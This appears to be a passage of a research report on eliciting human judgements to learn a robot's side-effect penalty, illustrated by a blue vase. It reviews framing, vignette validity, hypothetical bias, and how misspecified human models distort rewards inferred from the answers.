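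Bansal and colleagues also used ratings and comparisons from a language model to train systems that select the best of 64 responses. When people judged the results by comparison, the system trained on comparisons beat a reference model 45.1% of the time, and the one trained on ratings did so 39.2% of the time. When people judged by rating, the system trained on ratings did very slightly better. A designer who learns a penalty from one format and tests it with the same format may therefore overestimate how well the penalty works.

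### What the question asks people to judge

The wording of a question can also change which aspect of an event people consider. This has been a concern in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare examples of behaviour and a learner infers a reward from their preferences. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people a simple delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. The participants then compared pairs of short paths.

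Partial return compares two paths by the points collected along each, while regret compares them by how far the driver's moves fell short of the best available ones. A driver who turns away from the destination to pick up a coin does well on partial return but badly on regret.

Groups of nine people compared the same paths but answered different questions. Compared with "Which path do you prefer?", the question "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers towards partial return by a small but statistically significant amount. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them slightly towards regret, but chance could explain that shift. In another version of the game, with groups of ten, the researchers tried "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about where each path left the vehicle, but it significantly moved answers towards regret, which they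 had not intended.

Changing the interface and training people had clearer effects. In groups of about 40, people's preferences shifted towards partial return or regret when the screen displayed that number for each path, although nobody had told them to use it. Training people to calculate one of the numbers also worked in groups of ten. The experiments that changed only the question had too few people to establish how large the effect of wording is, but they show that a designer cannot count on a new wording to have only the intended effect.

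An owner asked "Would you object to a white vase?" judges an outcome, while an owner asked "Would the robot be wrong to turn your vase white?" judges a decision. The second question is harder to answer for an unreachable state. Regret is a comparison between an action and the best available alternative, but the robot has no action that leads to an intact white vase. The owner has to invent one, such as painting the vase, and may then object to the act of painting.

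#### When two requests mean the same thing

Small differences in wording can come with large differences in ratings. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. They identified three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent in meaning and compared each person's two ratings within a pair. In 70.8% of the 281 comparisons, the ratings differed by no more than 15 points, but in 16.7% they differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded version.

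Wording probably does not explain all of this variation. No one in the dataset rated the same request twice, so the data don't show how much the ratings would have varied with identical wording. In a second dataset, people judged identical or nearly identical exchanges more than once, and 19.9% of their paired ratings differed by at least 15 points, compared with about 29% for the reworded pairs. The datasets involved different tasks, so the gap between these figures only roughly indicates how much variation wording adds.

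The reactor requests also may not have been equivalent. One mentioned ignoring alarms, and the other mentioned maximizing power output, which could sound like ordinary engineering. Similarly, a designer who changes "a white vase" to "your vase, now white" may think he has changed only the words, while the vase's owner thinks he has described a different event.

### One vase or two, a sentence or a picture

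A designer who shows the white vase beside the blue one makes it obvious that the question is about colour. This should help the owner ignore everything else, but it can also encourage her to give the answer she thinks she ought to give.

In *Designing Valid and Reliable Vignette Experiments for Survey Research*, Steiner, Atzmüller and Su (2016) wanted to avoid that second effect when they asked Austrians about fair pay for men and women. Each respondent judged nine invented employees, either all men or all women, so nobody could compare a man with an otherwise identical woman and adjust the answer to fit social norms. This method works for estimating a population's average view, but a designer who needs one owner's penalty cannot put her in both groups. The closest alternative is to show her the vases on separate occasions.

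However, asking about each case separately can distort the subtraction. Slovic's experiment with two bets showed that people can rate the worse option higher when they judge each one separately. The psychologist Christopher Hsee has described similar cases as a "less-is-better" effect. Steiner and colleagues also note that people's judgements of a case can depend on the other cases in the set. The learner needs both objections on the same scale, so showing the vases together is probably better unless the owner has some reason to hide her opinion about colour.

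There is less evidence about pictures. *Vignette Analysis* (Verneuer-Emre, Eifler and Dülmer, 2022) summarizes an experiment on fear of crime by Stefanie Eifler and Knut Petzold, in which some people saw photographs and others read descriptions. The format mattered only for features of the setting, such as darkness. It also describes a study by Mengyao Hu and colleagues, in which pictures made people's answers to health questions quicker and more consistent than text did.

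People usually notice colour, like darkness, by looking, so they might give it more weight when they see a photograph of a white vase than when they read the word "white". This is only a guess, because nobody in these studies judged vases or impossible objects.

### The order of features and questions

A written query has to mention one feature first. In *First equals most important?* (Auspurg and Jäckle, 2012), about 300 students judged whether the pay of 20 invented employees was fair. Some students saw eight features per employee and others saw twelve, listed in one of two orders.

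The order of the features made no significant difference overall when there were eight, but with twelve it changed the effects of age, experience and time spent with the firm. Long service with the firm made students think a given salary was too high in one order and too low in the other. Listing a feature first did not consistently make it more important, so a designer cannot correct the answers by assuming that the first feature always gets too much weight.

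Auspurg and Jäckle calculated how much more a man had to earn than an equally qualified woman for students to consider both salaries fair. The estimate was 7.2% in one presentation order and 0.7% in the other. Gender had no statistically significant effect in either order, and the difference between the orders was not significant either, so chance could have produced both figures.

A query about breakage and colour is much simpler than a list of twelve features, so the order of those two words may not matter much. Longer queries could be more sensitive to order. Asking the students a second question about each employee produced an order effect with eight features, although it was only just significant.

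The order of questions can matter even when each question is short, as it did in the 1950 survey about communist journalists. An owner who has just answered a question about shards might see white as a sign of damage. If the designer asks about the white vase first, the owner has less reason to make that connection.

### Are strange cases more sensitive to wording?

Some evidence suggests that the order of features matters more when people judge unfamiliar cases. Auspurg and Jäckle cite Kumar and Gaeth (1991), who found order effects only for unfamiliar products. They also looked for a similar pattern among their own students. The table gives p-values for the order effect with twelve features. A lower value means stronger evidence that order mattered within that group.

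| How Auspurg and Jäckle divided the students | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Little or good knowledge of average earnings | 0.015 | 0.053 |
| Weak or strong attitudes about fairness | 0.005 | 0.036 |
| Found the task difficult or easy | 0.002 | 0.355 |

Auspurg and Jäckle conclude that order effects are stronger for people with little knowledge or weak attitudes. The first two rows give this little support, because the groups have similar results and the researchers tested each group separately, not the difference between them. They also measured attitude strength with a single question about whether it is hard to know what is just. In a review they cite, only one in seven tests supported the idea that weak attitudes make order effects stronger. The contrast between students who found the task difficult and those who found it easy is clearer, and may be the most relevant to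 an owner trying to picture an impossible vase.

Gain and loss wording can change people's answers even when the case is familiar. FORRT lists a study by Otterbring and colleagues (2021), who found the effect in the disease problem with both real and hypothetical diseases. The effect may still be weaker for some familiar cases than for strange ones.

Familiarity may also matter less than whether a person has any opinion on the subject. In the data that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, one person rated the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the exchange, a user wrote "Hello" and the AI system offered to help. This is familiar, but it gives people little to approve or disapprove of. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of identical content differed by at least 15 points, and classified 25 as answers from people with no real preference. Similarly,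 the owner might have no opinion about white vases despite having seen plenty of them.

None of these studies tested impossible states. Auspurg and Jäckle deliberately left out illogical cases such as doctors without a university degree, and the hypothetical disease in the framing experiments could have existed. It is therefore still unknown whether framing effects are larger for states that cannot occur.

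Wording may affect judgments about implausible states more than judgments about ordinary ones. When the owner of a blue vase imagines it broken, she can use what she knows about accidents to fill in whatever the question leaves out, but when she imagines an intact white version, she has little to go on except the wording. "Your vase" may make her think of repainting, while "a vase like yours" may not. The learner would then receive conflicting answers, although this would not strictly be a framing effect, because she would have inferred different facts from each wording.

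Researchers could test this by telling some owners that their vase can never be white and others that its maker can reglaze it in white. Both groups would answer the same two questions. If the wording changed the average objection by 5 points in the first group and by 1 in the second, the extra 4 points would be due to the first group's belief that their vase could never be white.

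## Do the answers match what people object to in real situations?

Suppose a designer asks an owner on five different days, in five different wordings, whether she would mind the robot moving her armchair, and she says no each time. Then she comes home, finds that the robot has moved it to the window, and is annoyed. Her answers were consistent but not valid, because they did not predict what she would object to in practice. Repeating or rewording the question cannot reveal this kind of error, since it only compares one answer with another. Finding the error requires comparing people's answers with how they react when the change happens.

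Researchers use the term hypothetical bias for the gap between what people say they would choose or pay and what they do when the choice has real consequences. The best-known cases involve money. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) point out in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* that the amounts people say they would pay for public goods often poorly predict what they would really pay. An owner asked whether she objects to a white vase also faces no consequences for her answer, since she will not have to live with the vase if she says it is fine and loses nothing if she objects.

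### Votes on real immigrants

Hainmueller and colleagues had an unusually good record of real decisions. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet that gave the applicant's age, sex, origin, education, language skills and degree of integration, and then voted in secret. The researchers knew what the leaflets said, so they could estimate how much each attribute mattered. Origin mattered most by far, and voters were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey or Yugoslavia than similar applicants from the Netherlands.

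In 2014, the researchers showed invented applicants with the same attributes to 1,979 citizens of those municipalities. Each person saw one of five formats. The researchers analysed the answers of people aged 30 or over who said they had voted in such referendums. Students and staff at a university in Zurich later answered in one of the same formats. The table shows how far, in percentage points, the 21 attribute effects in each survey were from those in the real votes.

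| Format | Average error | Largest error | People who accepted every applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table, accept or reject each | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two applicants in short paragraphs, accept or reject each | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| One applicant in a short paragraph | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| Two applicants in a table, choose one | 4 | 21 | Not allowed |
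| The same, with students and university staff | 7 | 28 | Not allowed |

The best format reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly, even though many Swiss people would be embarrassed to admit to it. The single paragraph looked most like the real leaflet but showed no statistically significant effect of origin, so the accuracy of the answers did not come from resembling the real decision.

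Hainmueller and colleagues think answers were more accurate when people saw two applicants at once because they put in more effort. Someone who accepts every applicant reveals nothing about which attributes matter to her, and fewer people did this when they saw applicants in pairs. People who saw pairs also spent about 60% more time on the task, without complaining more about its length or difficulty. This explanation fits the results well, though the study was not designed to test it. An owner who says "fine" to every picture of a vase would likewise give the learner weights of zero, and showing her the white vase beside the blue one might make her look more carefully. Accuracy also depended on who answered, as the students and staff had nearly twice the average error of ordinary voters in the same format.

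The survey was much worse at predicting how many applicants people would reject. Its best format predicted 21%, while the real figure was 37%. In the vase method, subtracting one answer from another would remove a constant understatement from w_b, but not from w_c. Suppose the owner with true weights w_b = 6 and w_c = 4 understates every objection by 3. She gives 7 for the broken vase and 1 for the intact white one, so the learner correctly sets w_b to 6 but sets w_c to 1 instead of 4. Asking about the intact blue vase would reveal the error only if the scale allowed an answer of −3, and a scale of objections normally starts at zero.

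### Employers who did not notice a name

A German study found almost no agreement between recruiters' survey answers and how their firms treated real applications. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 fictitious applications to firms advertising apprenticeships and recorded which led to an invitation. Eight weeks later, they invited the same firms to take part in a survey, without mentioning the earlier applications. Recruiters at 480 firms each judged eight invented applicants, each with a cover letter, a CV and a school certificate.

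| Feature of the applicant | Effect on real invitations | Effect on invitations in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish name, compared with a German one | −7.0 points | −0.1 points |
| Some university study without a degree, compared with none | +2.8 points (not significant) | −5.0 points |

The penalty for a Turkish name disappeared in the survey. This could be because recruiters did not want to look prejudiced, but that would not explain the result for unfinished university study, which employers can openly count for or against someone. The survey's overall invitation rate was roughly right, at 59% compared with 54% in reality, although its pool of applicants was somewhat different. The Swiss study got the effects right but the overall rate wrong.

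Forster and Neugebauer checked whether the survey did better among the recruiters who seemed most trustworthy. They looked separately at recruiters who did not tend to give flattering answers about themselves, those who answered slowly, those who found the applicants realistic, and those who made hiring decisions alone. None of these groups' answers came closer to the real results. This is discouraging for a designer who hopes to find valid answers by picking out the careful, honest owners.

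The Swiss survey did much better, for reasons that aren't obvious. Comparison cannot be the whole reason, because the German recruiters saw all eight applicants on one page before making their final choices. Nor can a lack of experience, since the recruiters hired apprentices for a living. Forster and Neugebauer suggest that surveys may better predict actions that take little effort than those that take a lot, and interviewing an applicant takes a firm far more time than voting takes a citizen. The Swiss survey may also have done better because the referendum was already much like a survey. Voters read a few facts about a stranger and marked a piece of paper, and answering the survey meant doing nearly the same thing, whereas an owner who finds her vase broken is reacting to the damage itself rather than to a description of it.

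Other comparisons have also had mixed results. Forster and Neugebauer cite four earlier studies that found large gaps and six, including the Swiss one, in which the relative effects agreed better. They still recommend such surveys for studying attitudes and judgements, which is what sociologists developed them for. A side-effect penalty involves both judgement and action, because the designer wants to know what the owner minds but in real life can observe it only through the owner's actions, such as complaining or switching the robot off.

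### Mice, volunteers and one-dollar bonuses

Moral dilemmas, like side-effect queries, describe situations most people have never been in. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn et al., 2018) reports an experiment in which students entered a room with an electroshock machine wired to two cages. The experimenter said that five mice in one cage would receive a painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button, which would send the shock to a single mouse in the other cage. The machine never delivered a shock. Of the 192 students who faced this choice, 16% did not press the button. Among 83 others who only read about the situation, 34% said they would not press it.

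All the students had also answered ten imaginary dilemmas about people. Their answers predicted what the second group said about the mice, but did not significantly predict what the first group did. The answers did predict how much the first group doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt. This is a little encouraging for a designer, because feeling uncomfortable is closer to minding something than pressing a button is.

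There are two reasons for caution. Students in the room were, on average, 55% certain that no shock would come, so the real dilemma was partly hypothetical too, although Bostyn et al. found the same results when they took this scepticism into account. The comparison between the groups is also weak, because a significant link in one group and a non-significant link in the other do not establish that the links differ. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, accepted this criticism and acknowledged that their study had less than a 50% chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference.

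*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* describes a larger experiment in which 794 participants could let two volunteers receive a real, painful shock or redirect it to a third. This time, answers to imaginary dilemmas moderately predicted what people did. Dries Bostyn, one of the researchers, calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. Bostyn writes that a person's first decision did not predict the second. This is possible even though two thirds of people repeated their choice. If, say, 80% pressed the button each time and the two decisions were unrelated, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% would repeat their choice by chance. So even a real decision can be a poor predictor of the next one, and a designer should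 not expect a hypothetical answer to predict it better.

The most favourable result comes from Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*. 301 people decided whether to pull a lever that would destroy other participants' one-dollar bonuses on one track to save those on another. Four to five years earlier, the same people had answered six imaginary dilemmas with people on the tracks. Their old answers significantly predicted their new choices, which is impressive after so long. However, Dickinson designed the study to detect small effects, so the link could be statistically significant but weak. Both tasks also used the same picture of a lever and two tracks, so anyone who applies a rule such as "save the larger number" whenever she sees that picture would tend to answer both the same way.

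People in these studies often gave answers that made them look better than their behaviour did. They were kinder to foreigners in surveys than in votes or hiring, and less willing to shock a mouse in theory than in practice. An owner who thinks it would be petty to object to a colour might understate w_c for the same reason. The German result for unfinished studies does not fit this pattern, so a designer can't simply add a few points to every answer.

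### Checking an answer about a state that cannot occur

All these researchers could make the event happen and watch, but the vase designer cannot. No one can see how the owner reacts when her blue vase breaks without showing white, or when it turns out to have been white all along. If the designer paints her vase or buys a white one, he sees only how she reacts to a painted vase or to somebody else's.

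He can still test the penalty that he infers from her answer. Suppose the owner objects to the imaginary white vase at 5, so the learner settles on the even split of w_b = 5 and w_c = 5. These weights predict how much she will object in real cases where breakage and colour come apart, and different explanations of her answer lead to different predictions:

| Why she answered 5 | Her vase, repainted white | A vase of solid blue glass, broken | A white vase taken out of blue wrapping |
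|---|---|---|---|
| She minds white | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| She minds the repainting she imagined | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| The picture looked strange | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The first row shows what the learner expects. The repainted vase is a bad test on its own, though it seems the most natural one because it looks just like the state in the question. An owner who imagined a repainting when she answered will object at 5 to a real one, so the learner's prediction will come true for the wrong reason. The blue glass vase is a better test because nobody has painted it. If she objects to its breakage at 10, her earlier answer was not about the color white.

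Hainmueller and colleagues did something similar on a large scale. They used the weights from their surveys to predict how people had voted on each real applicant, then compared the predictions with the votes. The correlation was 0.44 for the best survey format. Weights estimated from the votes themselves reached only 0.58, which is a fairer standard than 1 because even correct weights leave much of what people do unexplained.

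The vase test has the same difficulty with far less data. The owner might object more to broken glass because it is sharp, less because the vase was cheap, or more because she is in a bad mood that day, and none of these reasons has anything to do with w_b. One accident is therefore weak evidence, and a designer can't reasonably keep breaking her vases to average out these effects. He could use cheap vases that she has agreed to lose, or wait for accidents in many homes and see whether the owners' earlier answers predicted their complaints.

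A designer who has a real blue glass vase doesn't need to ask about the impossible one, so the check is most useful for testing his method of asking. If his questions about impossible states give weights that match what people object to in real situations, for features that sometimes occur separately, he has some reason to trust the same kind of question about features that always occur together.

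### Is there a right answer?

Calling the owner's answer wrong assumes there is a fact about how she would react. On one view, that fact is her disposition to react in a certain way. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and the owner may likewise be disposed to object to a white vase she will never see. Her answer describes that disposition and can be mistaken.

Methods that learn from human choices usually take this for granted. In their standard model, called Boltzmann rationality, the probability that a person chooses option c is proportional to

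exp(β·U(c))

where U(c) is how much she values the option and β is how reliably she chooses what she values. If she values a blue vase 1 point more than a white one, she picks blue 73% of the time when β = 1 and 95% of the time when β = 3. This is the stable preference with noise again, with U(c) in place of θ.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue instead that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. If so, the owner may have had no opinion of the white vase to misreport.

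The first view has particular trouble with impossible states, because we can't say how the owner would react without saying how the state came about. If the potter had chosen a white glaze forty years ago, the owner would probably be fond of a white vase today. If her blue vase turned white overnight, she would probably be alarmed. Both answers could accurately describe her dispositions, and "Would you object to your vase being white?" leaves unclear which one the designer wants. A defender of dispositions can reply that the question is badly put, and that there is a fact about each version once it is spelled out. This seems right for the potter's choice. It is less convincing for the overnight change, where the owner would have to work out what else is true in a world where glazes change color overnight.

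On the second view, too, some answers are better than others. Suppose the designer has told the owner that nobody altered the vase, but the owner objects because repainting would ruin an heirloom. She has made a mistake by her own standards, whether or not she had a stored preference about white.

Experiments are unlikely to settle this. Bostyn's participants often reversed their decision the second time, which may mean that they made up their minds on the spot or that they had a lasting disposition to share out pain equally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a more general obstacle, which Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann described in 2018. The same behaviour always fits many combinations of preferences and errors, including the absurd one in which people consistently choose what they like least. More answers from the owner would not rule these out without some assumption about the mistakes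 she makes.

A designer can leave that question open because he needs only to predict how the owner will react. When the robot breaks a blue glass vase, she will have some reaction, whether she retrieves it or forms it as she looks at the pieces. Her earlier answer was good if it led to a penalty that fits this reaction. Her view of the white vase matters only through its effect on the penalty, since the robot can never produce a white vase.

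### What if she really does dislike the odd colour?

So far, this report has counted an objection caused by strangeness as an error, but it could reflect a real preference. The owner may dislike a white version of her vase because she likes her things to look the way they always have. That is as much a preference as not wanting the vase broken. A designer who discards it because the state was impossible is deciding for her what she is allowed to care about.

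She would be right, but it doesn't follow that w_c should be 5. If she minds her belongings changing, the robot should leave her blue vase alone when it is holding a paintbrush, but it can unwrap a white one. A penalty on white gets the second case wrong because the learner has attached her real preference to the wrong feature.

She may also dislike strange-looking objects in general. Her reaction to a strange object that exists, such as a luminous green vase, would show whether she does. If she wants it out of the house, the learner needs a feature for strangeness. If she laughs and puts flowers in it, she probably objected to the picture itself rather than to the strangeness of the object it showed.

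### From possible states to impossible ones

The studies of Swiss applicants, German apprentices, caged mice and one-dollar bonuses all concerned states that could occur, so applying their results to the white vase is a matter of judgement.

The question about the vase should be easier to answer accurately in some ways, because few people are ashamed of their taste in vases and objecting to one takes much less effort than interviewing an applicant. It is harder in other ways, because the most accurate answers came from people who had made the same kind of decision before and took the task seriously. Bostyn et al. also suspect that inexperience is one reason why imaginary dilemmas mislead. The owner knows white vases and her own vase, but she cannot have any experience of her own vase being white, and she is unlikely to put her best effort into a question that strikes her as silly.

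The bad results therefore probably apply here more than the good ones. If experienced recruiters can't say how they treat a name on an application, we have no reason to expect an owner to do better with an object that can't exist. The Swiss success depended on conditions that an impossible state may remove. It still gives some hope that the owner's answers will rank a large concern, such as breakage, above a small one, such as colour. But even the best Swiss format was badly wrong about how often people say no, so it gives no reason to trust the exact number.

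Researchers could test this directly with states that people believe are impossible but that can actually occur. For example, some glazes change colour when warm. An experimenter could give people a blue vase with a glaze that turns white, without telling them that it changes colour. After a month, the experimenter would ask whether they would object if the vase were white, then pour in hot water and compare their reactions with their answers.

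## What does an unreliable answer do to the learned penalty?

Without an experiment like the one with the colour-changing glaze, a designer can't tell how many owners would object to a white vase only because it is strange. The learner still has to assume a number to interpret the owners' answers, and a wrong number can reverse its conclusion.

### Ten owners, six objections

Suppose ten people each own an identical blue vase and all share one view, though the designer doesn't know which. Under hypothesis B they mind the vase being broken, so w_b = 10 and w_c = 0. Under hypothesis C they mind it being white, so w_b = 0 and w_c = 10. The designer considers the hypotheses equally likely, so the odds of C against B are 1 to 1. He then asks each owner whether she would object to her vase being intact but white. Six say they would and four say they wouldn't.

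By Bayes' rule, each answer multiplies the odds of C over B by the answer's probability under C divided by its probability under B. The rates below are invented.

A naive learner assumes that people answer wrongly 10% of the time, whichever view they hold. It therefore expects 90% to object under C and 10% under B. Each objection multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each "no objection" by 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. The ten answers give

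9⁶ × (1/9)⁴ = 9² = 81

so the probability of C is 81/82, or 98.8%.

An informed learner knows that 60% of the people who mind only breakage will still object to the white vase, because it is odd. Each objection now multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and each "no objection" by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The same ten answers give

1.5⁶ × 0.25⁴ ≈ 11.39 × 0.0039 ≈ 0.044

so the probability of C is 0.044/1.044, or about 4%.

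The naive learner predicted either nine objections or one, and it chose C because the actual number, six, was closer to nine. The informed learner predicted either nine or six. For this learner, one owner who doesn't object is stronger evidence against C than three objections are for it.

If each learner averages the weights over the two hypotheses, the penalties come out as follows:

| Learner | Probability of C | w_b | w_c |
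|---|---|---|---|
| Has not asked anyone | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| Naive | 98.8% | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Informed | 4% | 9.6 | 0.4 |

If the owners really mind breakage, the naive learner would have done better not to ask. With the even split, the robot walks around a blue glass vase when the shortcut is worth 3, but after the ten answers it smashes the vase for a shortcut worth 1.

A learner that allows for oddness can still recognize people who really dislike white. If nine of the ten had objected, the informed learner's odds for C would have been 1.5⁹ × 0.25 ≈ 9.6, a probability of about 91%. The informed learner does need more answers than the naive learner to become equally sure.

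However, the informed learner needs to know both the 60% and the 90% rates. For a designer who knew neither, six objections out of ten would fit both hypotheses equally well, and the odds would stay at 1 to 1. The designer has to get the rates from another source, such as control questions about other odd objects.

### Why more answers do not help

If the designer asks 100 owners and 60 object, the naive learner's odds in favour of C, the same wrong conclusion, rise to 9²⁰, or about 12 billion billion to one. A larger survey also makes the learner less likely to be right by luck. When B is true and 60% of all owners would object, the chance that fewer than half of those asked object is 40% with one owner, 17% with ten and about 2% with 100.

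Random error, by contrast, can make the learner much too confident without leading it to the wrong hypothesis. Suppose B is true and people answer wrongly 30% of the time in either direction, while the learner still assumes 10%. If three of ten owners object, the learner's odds against C are 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, when they should be about 30 to 1. Mistakes in opposite directions largely cancel out, but objections to oddness are systematic errors that all go in the same direction.

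A systematic error does not always reverse the conclusion. The naive learner goes by whether more than half the owners object, so if oddness affected only 40% of those who mind breakage, enough answers would still lead it to B. But a minority can still skew the weights of a learner that averages ratings. If 40% of owners give a rating of 5 because the vase looks odd and the rest give 0, the average is 2, so the learner sets w_c to 2 and w_b to 8, however many people it asks.

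### "I don't know" and answers that never change

The designer might instead ask one owner ten times. Suppose she minds only breakage but thinks of repainting whenever she hears the question, so she objects every time. This is a persistent error, a wrong answer that a person gives each time the same question is asked. A naive learner that counts ten independent objections gets odds of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one, in favour of C. An informed learner that treats nine of them as copies multiplies the odds by 1.5 once and assigns C a probability of 60%.

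In Angluin and colleagues' formal models of unreliable answers, errors are persistent, meaning that asking again always produces the same reply. A learner tries to identify a rule that sorts cases into "yes" and "no". It can ask about a single case, as the designer does with the white vase. In some versions it can also propose a complete rule, which is either confirmed or met with a counterexample, a case that the rule sorts incorrectly. An imagined adversary picks a limited number of single cases for which the reply is "I don't know" in one model and the wrong answer in the other.

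They contrast this with an earlier model by Yasubumi Sakakibara, in which each repetition has its own independent chance of being wrong, so a learner can repeat every question until it is nearly certain of the right answer. Angluin and colleagues consider this model sensible when random transmission faults garble the answers. But an owner who always pictures a repainted vase will make the same error each time, so repeating the question doesn't help. If she contradicted herself, the learner would at least know that one of her answers was wrong.

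"I don't know" does less harm than a wrong answer. A learner that can handle wrong answers can also handle "I don't know", since it can replace each "I don't know" with a guess. Whether a learner that can handle "I don't know" can always handle wrong answers was an open question. In the vase example, the weights stay at 5 and 5 if the owner says she doesn't know, whereas a mistaken objection leads the naive learner to assign C a probability of 90%, which cuts w_b from 5 to 1.

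Missing answers can still force the learner to ask many more questions. Suppose a person objects only when every feature on a certain list is present, and 20 features could be on the list. A theorem in the paper implies that if she says "I don't know" about 21 well-chosen combinations of features, the learner can need at least 189 further questions to find the list.

The paper's algorithm handles wrong answers by using counterexamples, which are assumed to be always correct. It stores all counterexamples and checks them before asking about a new case. A wrong answer can add a false condition to the rule, but a later counterexample will remove that condition.

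For the robot, a counterexample would be a real event that shows the penalty is wrong, such as an owner's anger over a broken blue glass vase. The theory counts only the time needed to get this information, but here getting it means breaking a vase. The robot also can't get a counterexample while it stays in the first house, because every split of the weights makes the same predictions there.

### Does it matter how the learner labels a blur?

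In what Angluin and colleagues call the nonstrict version of their model, the learner doesn't have to classify the blurred images that Lang and Baum's volunteers couldn't identify. A rule counts as correct if its only mistakes are on cases that received the answer "I don't know".

Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1997), in *Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries*, make a similar assumption. Questions near the boundary of a category may receive wrong or "don't care" answers, but the learner will never have to classify examples from there. They show that a learner can still find a region enclosed by two flat boundaries under this assumption. Unreliable answers are therefore tolerable when they concern only cases the learner will never have to classify.

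The excuse does not cover the vase, even though an intact white version of the owner's blue vase will never come up either, because the penalty learner records impossible vases the same way as some ordinary ones. The digit program recorded a blur as a pattern of pixels that no clearly written digit shares. The penalty learner records the white vase as b = 0 and c = 1, which also describes any white porcelain vase on a shelf. It records the impossible broken vase that is blue all over as b = 1 and c = 0, which also describes a shattered blue glass vase. If the learner can label the odd states as it likes, it can also get these ordinary objects wrong.

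The designer could add a feature that marks a state as impossible for the vase in question. This would separate the odd states from the ordinary ones, so the labels on the odd states would no longer matter. But the learner could then learn nothing about ordinary vases from the owner's answer, which was the designer's only reason for asking.

### How wrong can the assumed model of a person be?

The naive learner's error came from its assumptions about people, not from their answers. Researchers have studied how such mistaken assumptions affect learned rewards, mostly in learners that watch people act instead of asking them questions.

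In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared learners that knew what kind of irrationality a simulated person had with learners that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption impaired the learners' inferences about the person's rewards far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A learner that assumes she saw both concludes that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the larger one.

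#### Small errors in the model

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate the assumed model of the person has to be. They first studied tasks with a continuous range of actions. They proved that, for any set of observed actions, a hypothetical person could behave almost exactly as the model predicts and still lead the learner to a badly wrong reward, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The proof changes the person's behaviour at precisely the actions that appear in the data, and Hong and colleagues think real people are unlikely to deviate in this way.

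They then proved that, under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the average gap between the model and the person. Their experimental results were consistent with this, both for simulated people who were short-sighted or underestimated the role of chance and for ten real people who played a game about landing a spacecraft. The real players tended to misjudge gravity and crash, and the inferred reward steadily improved as the assumed model came closer to how they played.

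This optimism doesn't extend to the vase. First, Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single correct reward, but the data from the first house don't. Second, their condition requires the probability of each observed action to fall off in a regular way as the weights move in any direction. An objection to an ordinary broken vase violates this condition because it is equally probable under (10, 0) and (0, 10).

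Their measure of model error, applied to questions, might give a designer little warning that the learned penalty is wrong. Suppose he asks 100 questions. The model is exactly right on the 99 about ordinary vases, but for the white vase it predicts a 10% chance of an objection when the real chance is 60%. The error on that question is 0.75, but the average over all 100 is less than 0.01. The model looks excellent, even though the one question it gets wrong determines how the learner splits the weights. Here a small average error ruins the penalty without the kind of unlucky coincidence used in the proof.

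#### Which assumptions can be wrong?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, criticize the assumption of a single correct reward and reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They rate the distance between two rewards from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all courses of action in the same order. They show that no one can guarantee a distance below 0.5 if a learner is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future, or about which actions lead to which outcomes. But a learner using the Boltzmann model can be wrong by any amount about β, a person's reliability, and still recover the right order.

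This matches the difference between the 30% of random mistakes and the 60% of objections to oddness. A learner can misjudge how noisy people are and still reach the right conclusion, but it may not if it misjudges the direction of their errors. The results of Skalse and Abate concern the worst case, so they do not show that a typical learner does this badly. They also suggest that limiting the set of possible rewards, as the vase designer does when he considers only B and C, might avoid some of the trouble.

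#### Biased labels in language models

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in language models in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. They used thousands of test questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring, in which people give too much weight to the first information they receive. For each question, they paired the least biased answer with the most biased one, and they marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. A language model trained on these labels chose the better answer 1.8% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. Like the naive learner, it would have done better with no feedback. The result was about as bad with other fixed values of β. When they split the labels evenly, the model scored 47.9%, so the collapse came when biased labels were the majority.

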